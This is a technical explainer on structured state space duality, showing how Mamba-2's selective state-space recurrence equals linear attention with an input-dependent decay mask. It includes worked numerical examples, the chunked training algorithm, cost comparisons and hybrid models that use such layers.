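# Structured state space duality and the hidden attention matrices of Mamba

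## Attention, linear attention and selective state-space models

Mamba is a family of neural-network layers for text and other sequences. A Mamba layer is recurrent, meaning that it processes a sequence one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and carries forward a fixed-size state that summarizes the earlier tokens. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, instead use attention layers, which compare each token with every earlier one and so have to keep all of them in memory. Structured state space duality, a result published by Tri Dao and Albert Gu in 2024, shows that for one class of recurrent layers, which includes the core of Mamba-2, the recurrence and a particular kind of attention are two ways to compute the same function. Mamba layers outside that class still have a table of token-to-token weights implicit in their recurrence, which researchers use to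 draw attention maps for models without attention layers.

Some papers explain how transformers learn a task from examples in a prompt by treating linear attention, a simplified form of attention, as gradient descent. If Mamba-2 is linear attention with one extra factor, part of that explanation may also apply to it.

### What a sequence layer does

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in the stack applies the same small network to the vector at each position separately. A model with only such layers could never use an earlier word to interpret a later one. Sequence layers mix information between positions. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that self-attention is the only part of a transformer that acts across the sequence.

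Many sequence layers can be written as $Y = MX$, which Dao and Gu (2024) call a matrix transformation in *Transformers are SSMs*. $X$ has one row per token, and $M$ has one row and one column per token. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s content in the output at position $i$. In a model that generates text from left to right, every entry above the diagonal is zero, because later tokens must not influence earlier outputs.

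### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of token $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$, divided by the square root of their dimension $D$. The layer exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, an operation with the name softmax, and then averages the values with the resulting weights:

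$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{D})}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and each row sums to one. They form the matrix $M$ of the template, which people plot as an "attention map". A layer usually has several heads, which run this computation in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

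Attention must score on the order of $T^2$ pairs for a sequence of $T$ tokens. During generation, the model must also store the keys and values of all tokens so far in a key-value cache, which grows with each token.

### Linear attention

Katharopoulos and colleagues removed the quadratic cost by changing the similarity score. They replaced the exponential with a plain dot product, $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function applied to queries and keys (they used one that keeps every entry positive). With the exponential out of the way, the order of multiplication is free. Writing $q$ and $k$ for the vectors after $\phi$, and leaving the normalising division aside for a moment, the layer in matrix form is

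$$Y = (L \circ QK^\top)\,V,$$

where $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The same outputs come from a running sum:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

For each token, the model adds the outer product of the token's value and key to the state matrix $S_t$, then applies the query to the updated state to compute the output. The amount of computation per token is constant, and there is no cache that grows with the sequence. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than with an ordinary transformer on very long sequences.

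Overlap between keys limits what a query can recover from the state. Suppose two tokens have been written to the state, both with keys of length one, and the query equals the first key. The output is $v_1 + (k_2^\top k_1)\,v_2$. If the keys are perpendicular, the query recovers $v_1$ exactly. Otherwise the output also contains a multiple of $v_2$, and some overlap is unavoidable when there are more tokens than key dimensions. Softmax attention has less interference because the exponential can make one weight much larger than the rest. No finite state can reproduce softmax attention exactly, since the feature map that corresponds to the exponential has infinitely many dimensions.

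The original version also kept a running sum of keys, $z_t = z_{t-1} + k_t$, and divided the output by $z_t^\top q_t$ so that the weights still summed to one. Later designs often drop the division. Dao and Gu mention TransNormerLLM and RetNet, whose developers found the division unstable and put an ordinary normalisation layer after the attention instead. Without the division, the weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

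### State-space models

State-space models (SSMs) come from control theory, where they describe systems that change continuously. A state $h(t)$ with $N$ coordinates follows $h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t)$, and the output is $y(t) = C^\top h(t)$. Tokens arrive in discrete steps, so a neural network uses a discrete counterpart:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t.$$

The input $x_t$ is a single number, one channel of the token's vector. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the input enters it, and $C_t$ how the output is computed from it. A layer with $D$ channels runs $D$ copies of this recurrence, so its state holds $DN$ numbers in total. The update applies no nonlinear function to the state, unlike the updates in older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, so the recurrence can be unrolled into a matrix.

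In a selective SSM, $B_t$ plays the role of the key in linear attention, and $C_t$ that of the query. Linear attention carries its previous state forward unchanged at each step, as if $A_t$ were the identity. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) therefore describes linear attention as a degenerate linear SSM.

The first SSMs for deep learning, of which S4 is the best known, use the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step. The influence of token $j$ on output $t$ is then $C^\top A^{t-j} B$, which depends only on the distance between them. This makes the layer a convolution, a fixed pattern of weights slid along the sequence, and fast to train. But the layer also gives a filler word and a crucial name the same weight if they are the same distance from the output.

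### Selectivity and the step size

Gu and Dao demonstrated the weakness with a toy task called selective copying, in which the model must reproduce a few tokens placed at random positions among irrelevant ones. A plain S4 layer reached 18.3% accuracy. The same layer with coefficients computed from the current input reached 97.0%, and 99.8% inside the full Mamba architecture. In a second task, the model had to recall what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the model should predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". A two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved this task perfectly at a million tokens, while the attention baselines ran out of memory beyond 16,384.

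This dependence on the input is selectivity. A selective SSM computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token through learned projections. The underlying $A$ stays a fixed parameter, in Mamba a diagonal matrix of negative numbers. Discretisation, the conversion from the continuous system to the step-by-step one, then brings in $\Delta_t$ as the length of time for which the system runs on token $t$. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the rule that Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use:

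$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t.$$

The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new token is written. For a single coordinate with $A = -1$, $\Delta_t = 0.1$ keeps about 90% of the old state and gives a write strength of 0.1, while $\Delta_t = 2$ keeps about 14% and gives a write strength of 2. Writing a token strongly therefore also erases much of the earlier state, unless the layer has learned to use a larger $B_t$ instead of a larger step. Linear attention does not have this link because it writes every token without erasing anything.

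The Mamba paper and its released code compute the write differently. The paper uses the zero-order hold, which treats the input as constant during the step. For $A = -1$ this gives a write strength of $1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$, which equals the fraction that the state loses. Gu and Dao show that in the one-coordinate case this reduces to the classical gated recurrence $h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, with $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The released code, as Lahoti and colleagues note, uses the simpler $\Delta_t B_t$. The two write strengths are close for small steps (0.095 and 0.1 in the example above), but at $\Delta_t = 2$ they are 0.86 and 2. Papers also differ in notation, since Dao and Gu fold the factor $\Delta_t$ into $B_t$, as the general recurrence above does, while Lahoti and colleagues write it out.

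Mamba-1 gives each state coordinate its own entry of $A$, so one step size produces $N$ different rates of forgetting. The default initialisation sets the entries to $-1, -2, -3$ and so on. With $\Delta_t = 0.1$, the first coordinate keeps 90% of its content per token and the tenth 37%. Mamba-2 has a single decay factor $a_t$ for the whole state of a head, where a head is now a group of 64 or 128 channels that share $a_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. Stacking those channels into a vector $x_t$ gives

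$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t\, C_t,$$

which is the linear-attention recurrence with a decay in front of the old state.

### The Mamba block

The SSM sits inside a larger unit, the Mamba block, which a model repeats many times. In Mamba-1 the computation runs as follows.

1. Two linear projections widen each token's vector, normally by a factor of two, into a main branch $x$ and a side branch $z$.
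2. A short convolution combines each channel of $x$ with its values at a few preceding positions, and a nonlinear function follows. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba learns Markov chains in context, treats this step as a local memory.
3. Projections of the result give $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, and the selective SSM runs on $x$ with these coefficients.
4. The block multiplies the SSM's output, entry by entry, by a nonlinear function of $z$.
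5. An output projection brings the vector back to its original width, and the block adds it to its input.

People use "gate" for both the multiplication in step 4 and the decay factor inside the SSM, which causes some confusion. The multiplication rescales a position's output using that position's own vector and moves no information along the sequence. Gu and Dao insist on the distinction, and their results on selective copying, a toy task, support it. The full Mamba block, including the step 4 gate, scored only 56.4% with a non-selective S4 layer inside it.

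Mamba-2 rearranges the block to reduce synchronisation between GPUs. In Mamba-1 the coefficients $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the output of the convolution, so a block split across several GPUs has to synchronise twice. Mamba-2 computes them directly from the block's input, in parallel with $x$ and $z$, so it needs to synchronise only once. It also adds a normalisation layer just before the output projection, because Dao and Gu saw instabilities in larger models without it. They report that the new core layer runs two to eight times faster than Mamba-1's. In their review *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) caution that this figure is for one layer on one GPU, not a whole model.

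### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, will usually produce the French translation. A transformer can attend to the examples in its cache at any time. A model with only Mamba layers has to keep whatever it needs from the examples in its states, except for the last few tokens, which its short convolutions can reach.

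### From 2020 to current models

Linear attention was introduced in 2020 to reduce the computation transformers need. S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published in 2022, was designed to remember information over very long signals. According to Somvanshi and colleagues, it was the first model to beat chance on Path-X, a benchmark with sequences of 16,384 steps. State-space models performed worse than attention on text until Mamba appeared in December 2023. Mamba's 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on six standard language tests, compared with 59.1% for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer trained on the same data, and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice the size.

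In March 2024, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf unrolled Mamba's recurrence in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and extracted attention matrices from it. Dao and Gu published the duality in May, together with Mamba-2. $A$ had become simpler with each generation, from structured complex matrices in S4 to a real diagonal matrix in Mamba-1 and a single number in Mamba-2. Mamba-3, from March 2026, partly reverses this trend by restoring complex values. Positive real decay factors cannot represent rotation, and Mamba-2 does no better than guessing at tasks such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-3 can handle these tasks, and Lahoti and colleagues found that it matches Mamba-2's language-modelling quality with half the state size.

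Large models now routinely use such layers. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes a model of 550 billion parameters that interleaves Mamba-2 layers with fewer attention layers and with mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Each Mamba-2 layer has 256 heads with 64 channels each and a state size of 128, so it stores about 2.1 million numbers, whatever the length of the text. An attention layer in the same model stores 512 numbers per token, so it stores more than a Mamba-2 layer after 4,096 tokens and roughly 250 times as much at the model's limit of a million tokens. NVIDIA also reports 1.6 to 5.9 times the throughput of three competing models, but that comparison used different serving software for the competitors and reflects several design choices besides Mamba.

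Other developers have made similar choices. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) has 52 layers, including 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Kimi's 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 relies on Kimi Delta Attention, a gated form of linear attention that Zhang, You and colleagues introduced in *Kimi Linear* (2025). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 such layers out of 93. The K3.1 Pro update of November 2026 did not change that number.

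All of these models keep some attention layers that can access individual earlier tokens, although in K3.1 Pro those layers attend to at most 2,048 selected positions per query. Somvanshi and colleagues conclude that attention still does better on tasks that depend on exact retrieval from the context, as one would expect when the alternative is a fixed-size state. A finding about Mamba-2 layers therefore covers only part of how such a hybrid processes its prompt.

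## From a recurrence to a masked attention matrix

Because an SSM's update is linear in the state, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weights form a matrix. Dao and Gu showed that when a single decay factor applies to the whole state, this matrix is the linear attention matrix multiplied entry by entry by a mask of decays.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Take one channel, start from an empty state, and substitute each update into the next:

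$$h_1 = B_1x_1,$$
$$h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2,$$
$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.$$

Each token enters the state through its own $B$, and every later $A$ then multiplies what it wrote. Reading the state out with $C_i$ gives $y = Mx$, where

$$M_{ij} = C_i^\top A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1} B_j \quad \text{for } j \le i,$$

and the entries above the diagonal are zero. On the diagonal the product of $A$ matrices is empty, which leaves $M_{ii} = C_i^\top B_i$. (Dao and Gu swap the two index letters and write $M_{ji} = C_j^\top A_j\cdots A_{i+1}B_i$, which is the same matrix.)

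In a selective SSM, the tokens determine $A$, $B$ and $C$, so $M$ changes with the input. The layer is linear in $x$ when these coefficients are held fixed, but the full map from input to output is nonlinear. Softmax attention also computes its weights from the tokens and then applies them linearly to the values.

### Semiseparable matrices

For $T$ tokens, $M$ has $T(T+1)/2$ entries on and below the diagonal, but an SSM cannot set them independently. Consider four tokens and the block of $M$ that connects the first two to the last two:

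$$\begin{bmatrix} C_3^\top A_3A_2B_1 & C_3^\top A_3B_2 \\ C_4^\top A_4A_3A_2B_1 & C_4^\top A_4A_3B_2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} C_3^\top A_3 \\ C_4^\top A_4A_3 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_2B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The left factor has $N$ columns and the right factor has $N$ rows, so the block has rank at most $N$ (the rank is the number of linearly independent rows). The same factorisation works for larger blocks and longer sequences. Applying the right factor to the first two inputs gives the state $h_2$, and the left factor computes what $h_2$ contributes to the later outputs. The earlier inputs therefore affect the later outputs only through the $N$ numbers in the state.

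A lower-triangular matrix is $N$-semiseparable if every block on or below its diagonal has rank at most $N$. Dao and Gu mention that some authors would call these matrices quasiseparable. By the factorisation above, every SSM with state size $N$ yields an $N$-semiseparable matrix. The converse is an established result in numerical linear algebra. For any $N$-semiseparable matrix, there are vectors $B_j$ and $C_i$ of length $N$, and $N \times N$ matrices $A_t$, that reproduce all its entries through the formula for $M_{ij}$. Together, the two directions make up Dao and Gu's Theorem 3.5, that running an SSM of state size $N$ is identical to multiplying by an $N$-semiseparable matrix.

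The theorem concerns the coefficients for one sequence. It does not imply that a particular trained layer can produce every such matrix, since the layer must compute its coefficients from the tokens using its learned projections.

Because these matrices have low rank, about $NT$ numbers are enough to describe one, and multiplying it by a vector takes time proportional to $NT$. Dao and Gu conclude that even an SSM with dense, unstructured $A_t$ runs in that time after some preprocessing, although its $A$ matrices alone contain $TN^2$ numbers. But the preprocessing takes a lot of computation and uses operations that GPUs perform slowly, so practical models still restrict $A$ to a simple form.

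The case $N = 1$ matters most for the duality. Apart from scale factors from $B$ and $C$, a 1-semiseparable matrix has ones on its diagonal and products of the scalars $a_t$ below it. Multiplying this matrix by $x$ gives the same result as the recurrence $y_t = a_ty_{t-1} + x_t$.

### One decay factor for the whole state

Now let $A_t = a_tI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, as in Mamba-2. A number can move freely through a matrix product, so the decays come out in front:

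$$M_{ij} = (a_i a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1})\,(C_i^\top B_j).$$

The first bracket contains only decay factors, and the second is a dot product between one vector from position $i$ and one from position $j$. With the first brackets collected in the decay mask $L$, and the vectors $C_i$ and $B_j$ stacked as the rows of matrices $C$ and $B$, the result is

$$M = L \circ (CB^\top), \qquad L = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & & & \\ a_2 & 1 & & \\ a_3a_2 & a_3 & 1 & \\ a_4a_3a_2 & a_4a_3 & a_4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

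Causal linear attention has the form $(L \circ QK^\top)V$ with ones in place of the decays. The two formulas match term by term.

| State-space model | Attention |
|---|---|
| $C_i$, reads the state | query $q_i$ |
| $B_j$, writes to the state | key $k_j$ |
| $x_j$, the input | value $v_j$ |
| $a_i\cdots a_{j+1}$, accumulated decay | mask entry $L_{ij}$ |
| state size $N$ | dimension of queries and keys |
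| channels per head $P$ | dimension of values |

One algorithm updates a state and the other builds $M$ instead, but in exact arithmetic they produce the same output for every input.

The decays can't be pulled out in front if the coordinates of the state decay at different rates, as they do in Mamba-1. The product of the $A$ matrices then stays between $C_i$ and $B_j$. Rochau (2026) notes in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* that such a layer may need a separate mask for each coordinate.

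Here the step size is folded into $B_t$, so the key is really $\Delta_jB_j$. Lahoti and colleagues instead put the step size in the mask, multiplying column $j$ of $L$ by $\Delta_j$. Both conventions give the same product $M$, but plots of the mask or of the key-query scores will differ.

### Three tokens, computed both ways

A small example with state size 2 and one channel shows the equality in numbers. The decay factors are $a_2 = 0.5$ and $a_3 = 0.8$, and the tokens have these coefficients:

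| Token | $B$ (key) | $C$ (query) | $x$ (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 |

The recurrence gives:

- $h_1 = 2\,(1,0) = (2,0)$, so $y_1 = 1\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 0 = 2$.
- $h_2 = 0.5\,(2,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (1,1)$, so $y_2 = 1 + 1 = 2$.
- $h_3 = 0.8\,(1,1) + 3\,(1,1) = (3.8,\,3.8)$, so $y_3 = 3.8 + 2\cdot 3.8 = 11.4$.

For the attention form, compute the dot product of each query with the keys up to its own position, and multiply by the mask:

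$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 1 & \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \circ \begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 1 & 1 & \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 1 & \\ 0.4 & 1.6 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $x = (2, 1, 3)$ gives $2$, $0.5\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 2$, and $0.4\cdot 2 + 1.6\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 3 = 11.4$, matching the recurrence.

The first token's weight in the last output is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.4$, because both decays have acted on it and the score between its key and the last query is 1. The second token has decayed only once, by 0.8, and has a score of 2, so its weight is 1.6. The rows sum to 1, 1.5 and 5 because this form does not normalise them as softmax does.

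The example also satisfies the rank condition. The block in rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2 has determinant $0.5\cdot 1.6 - 1\cdot 0.4 = 0.4$, so its rank is 2, the most that a state of size 2 allows. With only three tokens, no block on or below the diagonal could have a higher rank anyway, so the condition excludes nothing. It becomes very restrictive in long texts. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens with $N = 128$, the block that connects the first half to the second has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns but a rank of at most 128.

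### The same result from the attention side

Dao and Gu also derive the duality without starting from a state-space model. Masked attention without the softmax combines four arrays, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $L$, into one output. For position $t$ and value channel $p$,

$$Y_{tp} = \sum_{s}\sum_{n} L_{ts}\,Q_{tn}\,K_{sn}\,V_{sp},$$

where $s$ runs over source positions and $n$ over the dimensions of queries and keys. Sums like this are tensor contractions. The order in which a program carries out the sums and products changes the cost but not the answer.

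The usual order is to combine $Q$ and $K$ first, summing over $n$ to get a $T \times T$ table of scores, then multiply the table by $L$ entry by entry, and finally multiply by the values and sum over $s$. Because of the table's size, the amount of computation is quadratic in $T$.

The other order begins with $V$ and $K$ and leaves $Q$ for last:

$$Z_{spn} = V_{sp}K_{sn}, \qquad H_{tpn} = \sum_s L_{ts}Z_{spn}, \qquad Y_{tp} = \sum_n Q_{tn}H_{tpn}.$$

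The first and last of these operations work on each position separately. Only the middle one, multiplication by $L$, moves information between positions. If $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal, this multiplication computes a running sum. If $L$ is the decay mask, it computes the recurrence $H_t = a_tH_{t-1} + Z_t$, which is the SSM's state update. In the three-token example, $Z$ is $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,3)$, and applying $L$ gives $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3.8,3.8)$, the same states as before.

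This argument also fills a gap in the usual explanation of linear attention. That explanation relies on the associativity of matrix multiplication, $(QK^\top)V = Q(K^\top V)$, as the companion blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* describes. The identity holds without a mask, but a causal model needs one, and the entry-by-entry product with $L$ prevents this regrouping. According to Dao and Gu, the original linear attention paper stated the causal version without proof. Reordering the contraction proves it and shows that the linear running time comes from fast multiplication by $L$.

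The argument also holds for masks $L$ other than matrices of ones or decays. Dao and Gu define structured masked attention as this four-way contraction with any mask that allows multiplication in less than quadratic time. As other ways to encode position, they suggest masks whose entries depend only on the distance between two positions (Toeplitz matrices) and masks built from Fourier matrices. The decay masks form the subfamily in which $L$ is 1-semiseparable. By Corollary 5.1, structured masked attention with a 1-semiseparable mask is the special case of a diagonal SSM in which the diagonal matrix is a multiple of the identity.

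### Linear attention and RetNet as special cases

Setting every $a_t = 1$ turns the decay mask into the ordinary causal mask, and the layer into linear attention.

A constant $a_t = \gamma$ gives $L_{ij} = \gamma^{\,i-j}$, which is RetNet's mask. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the score of a token ten positions back is multiplied by about 0.35, regardless of the input. Lahoti and colleagues point out that RetNet also rotates queries and keys by a fixed angle per position. The rotation changes only $Q$ and $K$, so the layer keeps the same form.

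*Chimera* (2025), which extends SSMs from sequences to general graphs, writes linear attention, RetNet and Mamba-2 as one recurrence with a decay factor and a write factor. These factors are both 1 in linear attention, $\gamma$ and 1 in RetNet, and $e^{-\Delta_t}$ and $\Delta_t$ in Mamba-2 if the head's constant $A$ is $-1$. In Mamba-2, the effect of distance therefore depends on the tokens in between. $L_{ij}$ can stay close to 1 across a long run of tokens with small step sizes, while one token with a large step size reduces the weight of everything before it. Dao and Gu describe the mask as a relative position encoding that depends on the input. They credit Tobias Katsch's concurrent GateLoop (2023) with the same interpretation and the same quadratic form.

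A decay factor of zero erases the previous state. Dao and Gu use this to train on several documents joined into one long sequence. They set $a_t = 0$ at the start of each new document, which zeroes every entry of $L$ that links positions on opposite sides of the boundary. No document then influences the next one, and the batch needs no padding.

### What the dictionary made possible

Because the parts of an SSM can be described in attention terms, Dao and Gu could try design choices from transformers directly. One such choice is what the heads share. Many transformers save memory by sharing keys and values across heads, which is known as multi-query attention. Mamba instead has a multi-value pattern, in which all channels share the vectors $B_t$ (keys) and $C_t$ (queries) but have separate inputs $x_t$ (values).

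Dao and Gu compared the patterns in models of about 126 million parameters with equal total state size. The multi-value pattern reached a perplexity of 11.66, where lower means better text prediction. The multi-query pattern reached 12.62, and a pattern in which only the keys are separate reached 12.59. Fully separate heads reached 12.06, in a model with fewer layers to keep the parameter count about equal. Mamba-2 kept the multi-value pattern. Each of its heads has its own decay factors. When all heads in a layer share one set of $B_t$ and $C_t$ vectors, they also share $CB^\top$, so their matrices differ only through decay factors and step sizes.

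Other ideas from the linear attention literature did not help much. Dao and Gu tried several functions that earlier work had applied to queries and keys to imitate the exponential in the softmax. Random Feature Attention reached 11.57, compared with 11.58 for no function, while cosFormer reached 11.97 and Performer's positive random features 12.21. Restoring the division that makes each row sum to one made most variants unstable. Dao and Gu remark that the designers of these methods did not have a decay mask in mind, so the results may not be surprising.

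### Which masks allow a recurrence

Fast multiplication by $L$ is enough for fast training, when the whole sequence is available at once. During generation, the model also has to produce each new output with a constant amount of computation, however long the text has become. A general Toeplitz mask has fast algorithms for a complete sequence, but it does not allow this kind of generation, because the weights of all earlier tokens change with every step and no fixed-size summary tracks them in general.

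Theorem 5.2 characterises the masks that do allow it, under a specific definition. Let $u$ be any sequence and $w = Lu$. Multiplication by $L$ is autoregressive of order $k$ if each output depends only on the current input and the last $k$ outputs:

$$w_t = \mu_tu_t + \ell_{t1}w_{t-1} + \cdots + \ell_{tk}w_{t-k}.$$

The theorem states that $L$ must then be semiseparable. For the proof, move the earlier outputs to the left-hand side. The equations become $Fw = \mathrm{diag}(\mu)\,u$, where $F$ has ones on its diagonal, $k$ further bands of coefficients below it, and zeros elsewhere. Hence $L = F^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(\mu)$. A matrix with few bands is semiseparable, and inversion raises the rank of its blocks by at most one. For the mask of the three-token example the inverse relation is easy to check:

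$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 1 & \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ -0.5 & 1 & \\ 0 & -0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Dao and Gu's proof bounds the state size of $L$ by $k+1$, but a state of size $k$ is enough, because the last $k$ outputs can serve as the state.

In their introduction, Dao and Gu describe the result more broadly, saying they prove that any kernel attention method (linear attention with any finite feature map $\phi$) with a fast recurrent form must be an SSM. The proof covers only recurrences of the kind just defined, and in the appendix they call that definition a narrow technical one. The definition excludes methods with other kinds of constant-size memory, such as memory with a nonlinear update.

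Masks of higher rank than the decay mask are also possible. If $L$ has blocks of rank at most $r$ and the keys have $N$ dimensions, the blocks of $L \circ QK^\top$ have rank at most $rN$, so by Theorem 3.5 the layer is still an SSM, only with a larger state. Mamba-3 uses a mask of this kind. Its update writes the current token and also writes the previous token a second time:

$$h_t = \alpha_th_{t-1} + \beta_tB_{t-1}x_{t-1} + \gamma_tB_tx_t.$$

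Here $\alpha_t$ is the decay factor, and $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ are input-dependent write strengths. Unrolling the recurrence gives a mask that is the product of the decay mask and a two-band matrix, with $\gamma_t$ on the diagonal and $\beta_t$ just below it. Lahoti and colleagues note that setting the $\beta$ band to zero recovers Mamba-2's mask. They describe the newer layer as another instance of the duality, and it uses the same kind of training algorithm.

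### The block algorithm

Neither route is ideal for training. The recurrence needs few operations, but they are mostly elementwise multiplications and additions, which GPUs perform much more slowly than matrix multiplications, for which they have separate units. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* lists 312 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's A100 and 989 trillion on the H100, compared with 19 trillion and 67 trillion for ordinary arithmetic, though the matrix figures are for a lower-precision number format. The attention form consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, but the number of operations grows with the square of the sequence length.

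Dao and Gu therefore divide the sequence into chunks of $c$ tokens, which divides $M$ into blocks of $c$ rows and $c$ columns. The blocks on the diagonal describe how tokens within a chunk influence each other, and the attention form handles these. All other blocks have low rank and factor through the state. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each chunk, compute the outputs with the attention form, as if the state at the start of the chunk were empty.
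2. For each chunk, compute the final state that its own tokens would produce from an empty start.
3. Run the recurrence from chunk to chunk. The true state at the end of a chunk is the true state before it, multiplied by all the decays in the chunk, plus the state from step 2.
4. For each chunk, apply the queries to the true incoming state, with the decay since the start of the chunk, and add the result to the outputs from step 1.

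In the three-token example, let the first chunk contain tokens 1 and 2 and the second chunk token 3. Step 1 gives 2 for both tokens in the first chunk and 9 for token 3, which is that token's contribution to its own output. The first chunk ends in state $(1,1)$. Step 4 multiplies that state by $a_3 = 0.8$ and applies the query $(1,2)$, which gives 2.4. The output for token 3 is therefore $9 + 2.4 = 11.4$.

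Steps 1, 2 and 4 are matrix multiplications and run for all chunks at the same time. Only step 3 has to process the chunks in order, and with 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64, it combines 64 states instead of 4,096. Several GPUs can also split a long text this way, each processing one stretch and passing only its final state to the next. RetNet's earlier "chunkwise" mode is essentially this algorithm with a constant decay.

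Computing the mask inside a chunk by dividing one running product of decays by another can fail because single-precision arithmetic rounds very small products, such as $0.9^{1000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-46}$, to zero. Taking logarithms replaces the products with sums, but subtracting two large running sums loses too many digits. The reference code avoids subtraction by summing the logarithms separately for each starting position. According to the blog post, training without this precaution produces invalid numbers immediately. Reconstructing $M$ for a long prompt requires the same precaution.

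### Costs

Lahoti and colleagues count the floating-point operations exactly. For a text of $T$ tokens, chunks of length $c$, state size $N$ and $P$ channels per head, attention inside the chunks takes $2Tc(N+P)$ operations, and the work on states takes about $4TNP$. If $c$ and $P$ both equal $N$, the total is $8TN^2$. With a single chunk covering the whole text, the algorithm becomes the pure attention form and takes $4T^2N$ operations. For $N = 128$, both forms need the same number of operations at 256 tokens, and the attention form needs 64 times as many at 16,384 tokens.

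Dao and Gu compare growth rates for a head with $P = N$ and leave out constant factors:

| | Attention | SSM as a scan | Block algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | $T^2N$ | $TN^2$ | $TN^2$ |
| Operations per generated token | $TN$ | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Memory, simple implementation | $T^2$ | $TN^2$ | $TN$ |
| Mostly matrix multiplication | yes | no | yes |

Mamba-1 uses a scan, which is a parallel way to run a recurrence. The memory figure for the scan comes from storing every intermediate state, which Mamba-1's optimised code avoids. The paper is inconsistent about the compute needed for generation: Theorem 6.1 gives order $TN$ for inference, while the table gives $N^2$ per token. The table's figure fits the recurrence, since each new token updates a state of $N \times N$ numbers regardless of how much text came before.

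The block algorithm speeds up training and prompt processing, but not generation, because the model generates tokens one at a time and has no chunk to process in parallel. Lahoti and colleagues estimate that during generation a Mamba layer performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved to or from memory, whereas an H100 could perform about 295 matrix operations in the time it takes to move that byte. The GPU therefore spends most of its time waiting for the state to load from memory.

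### Measured speeds

In 2024, Dao and Gu measured the two- to eightfold speed-up over Mamba-1, with Mamba-1's optimised scan running at a state size of 64. They also compared the block algorithm with FlashAttention-2, a fast GPU implementation of softmax attention. The two were about equally fast at 2,000 tokens, and the block algorithm was 6 times faster at 16,000.

The time for Mamba-1's scan grows in proportion to the state size $N$, so Mamba-1 typically used $N = 16$. The block algorithm slows down much less as $N$ grows, so Mamba-2 could use state sizes of 64, 128 or more.

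On a recall task in which the model reads key-value pairs and must later return the value for each key, Mamba-2's accuracy rose consistently as its state size increased from 16 to 64 to 256. Mamba-2 also did much better than Mamba-1 when both had a state size of 16, but Dao and Gu write that they do not know which part of the architecture is responsible.

Timings of a single layer overstate the speed advantage of a whole Mamba-2 model at short sequence lengths. About half the layers in a transformer are simple feed-forward layers, which run very efficiently, while a pure Mamba-2 model of the same size has SSM layers throughout. Dao and Gu warned that Mamba-2 might therefore train more slowly than a transformer at around 2,000 tokens, and suggested replacing half of its SSM layers with feed-forward layers to speed it up.

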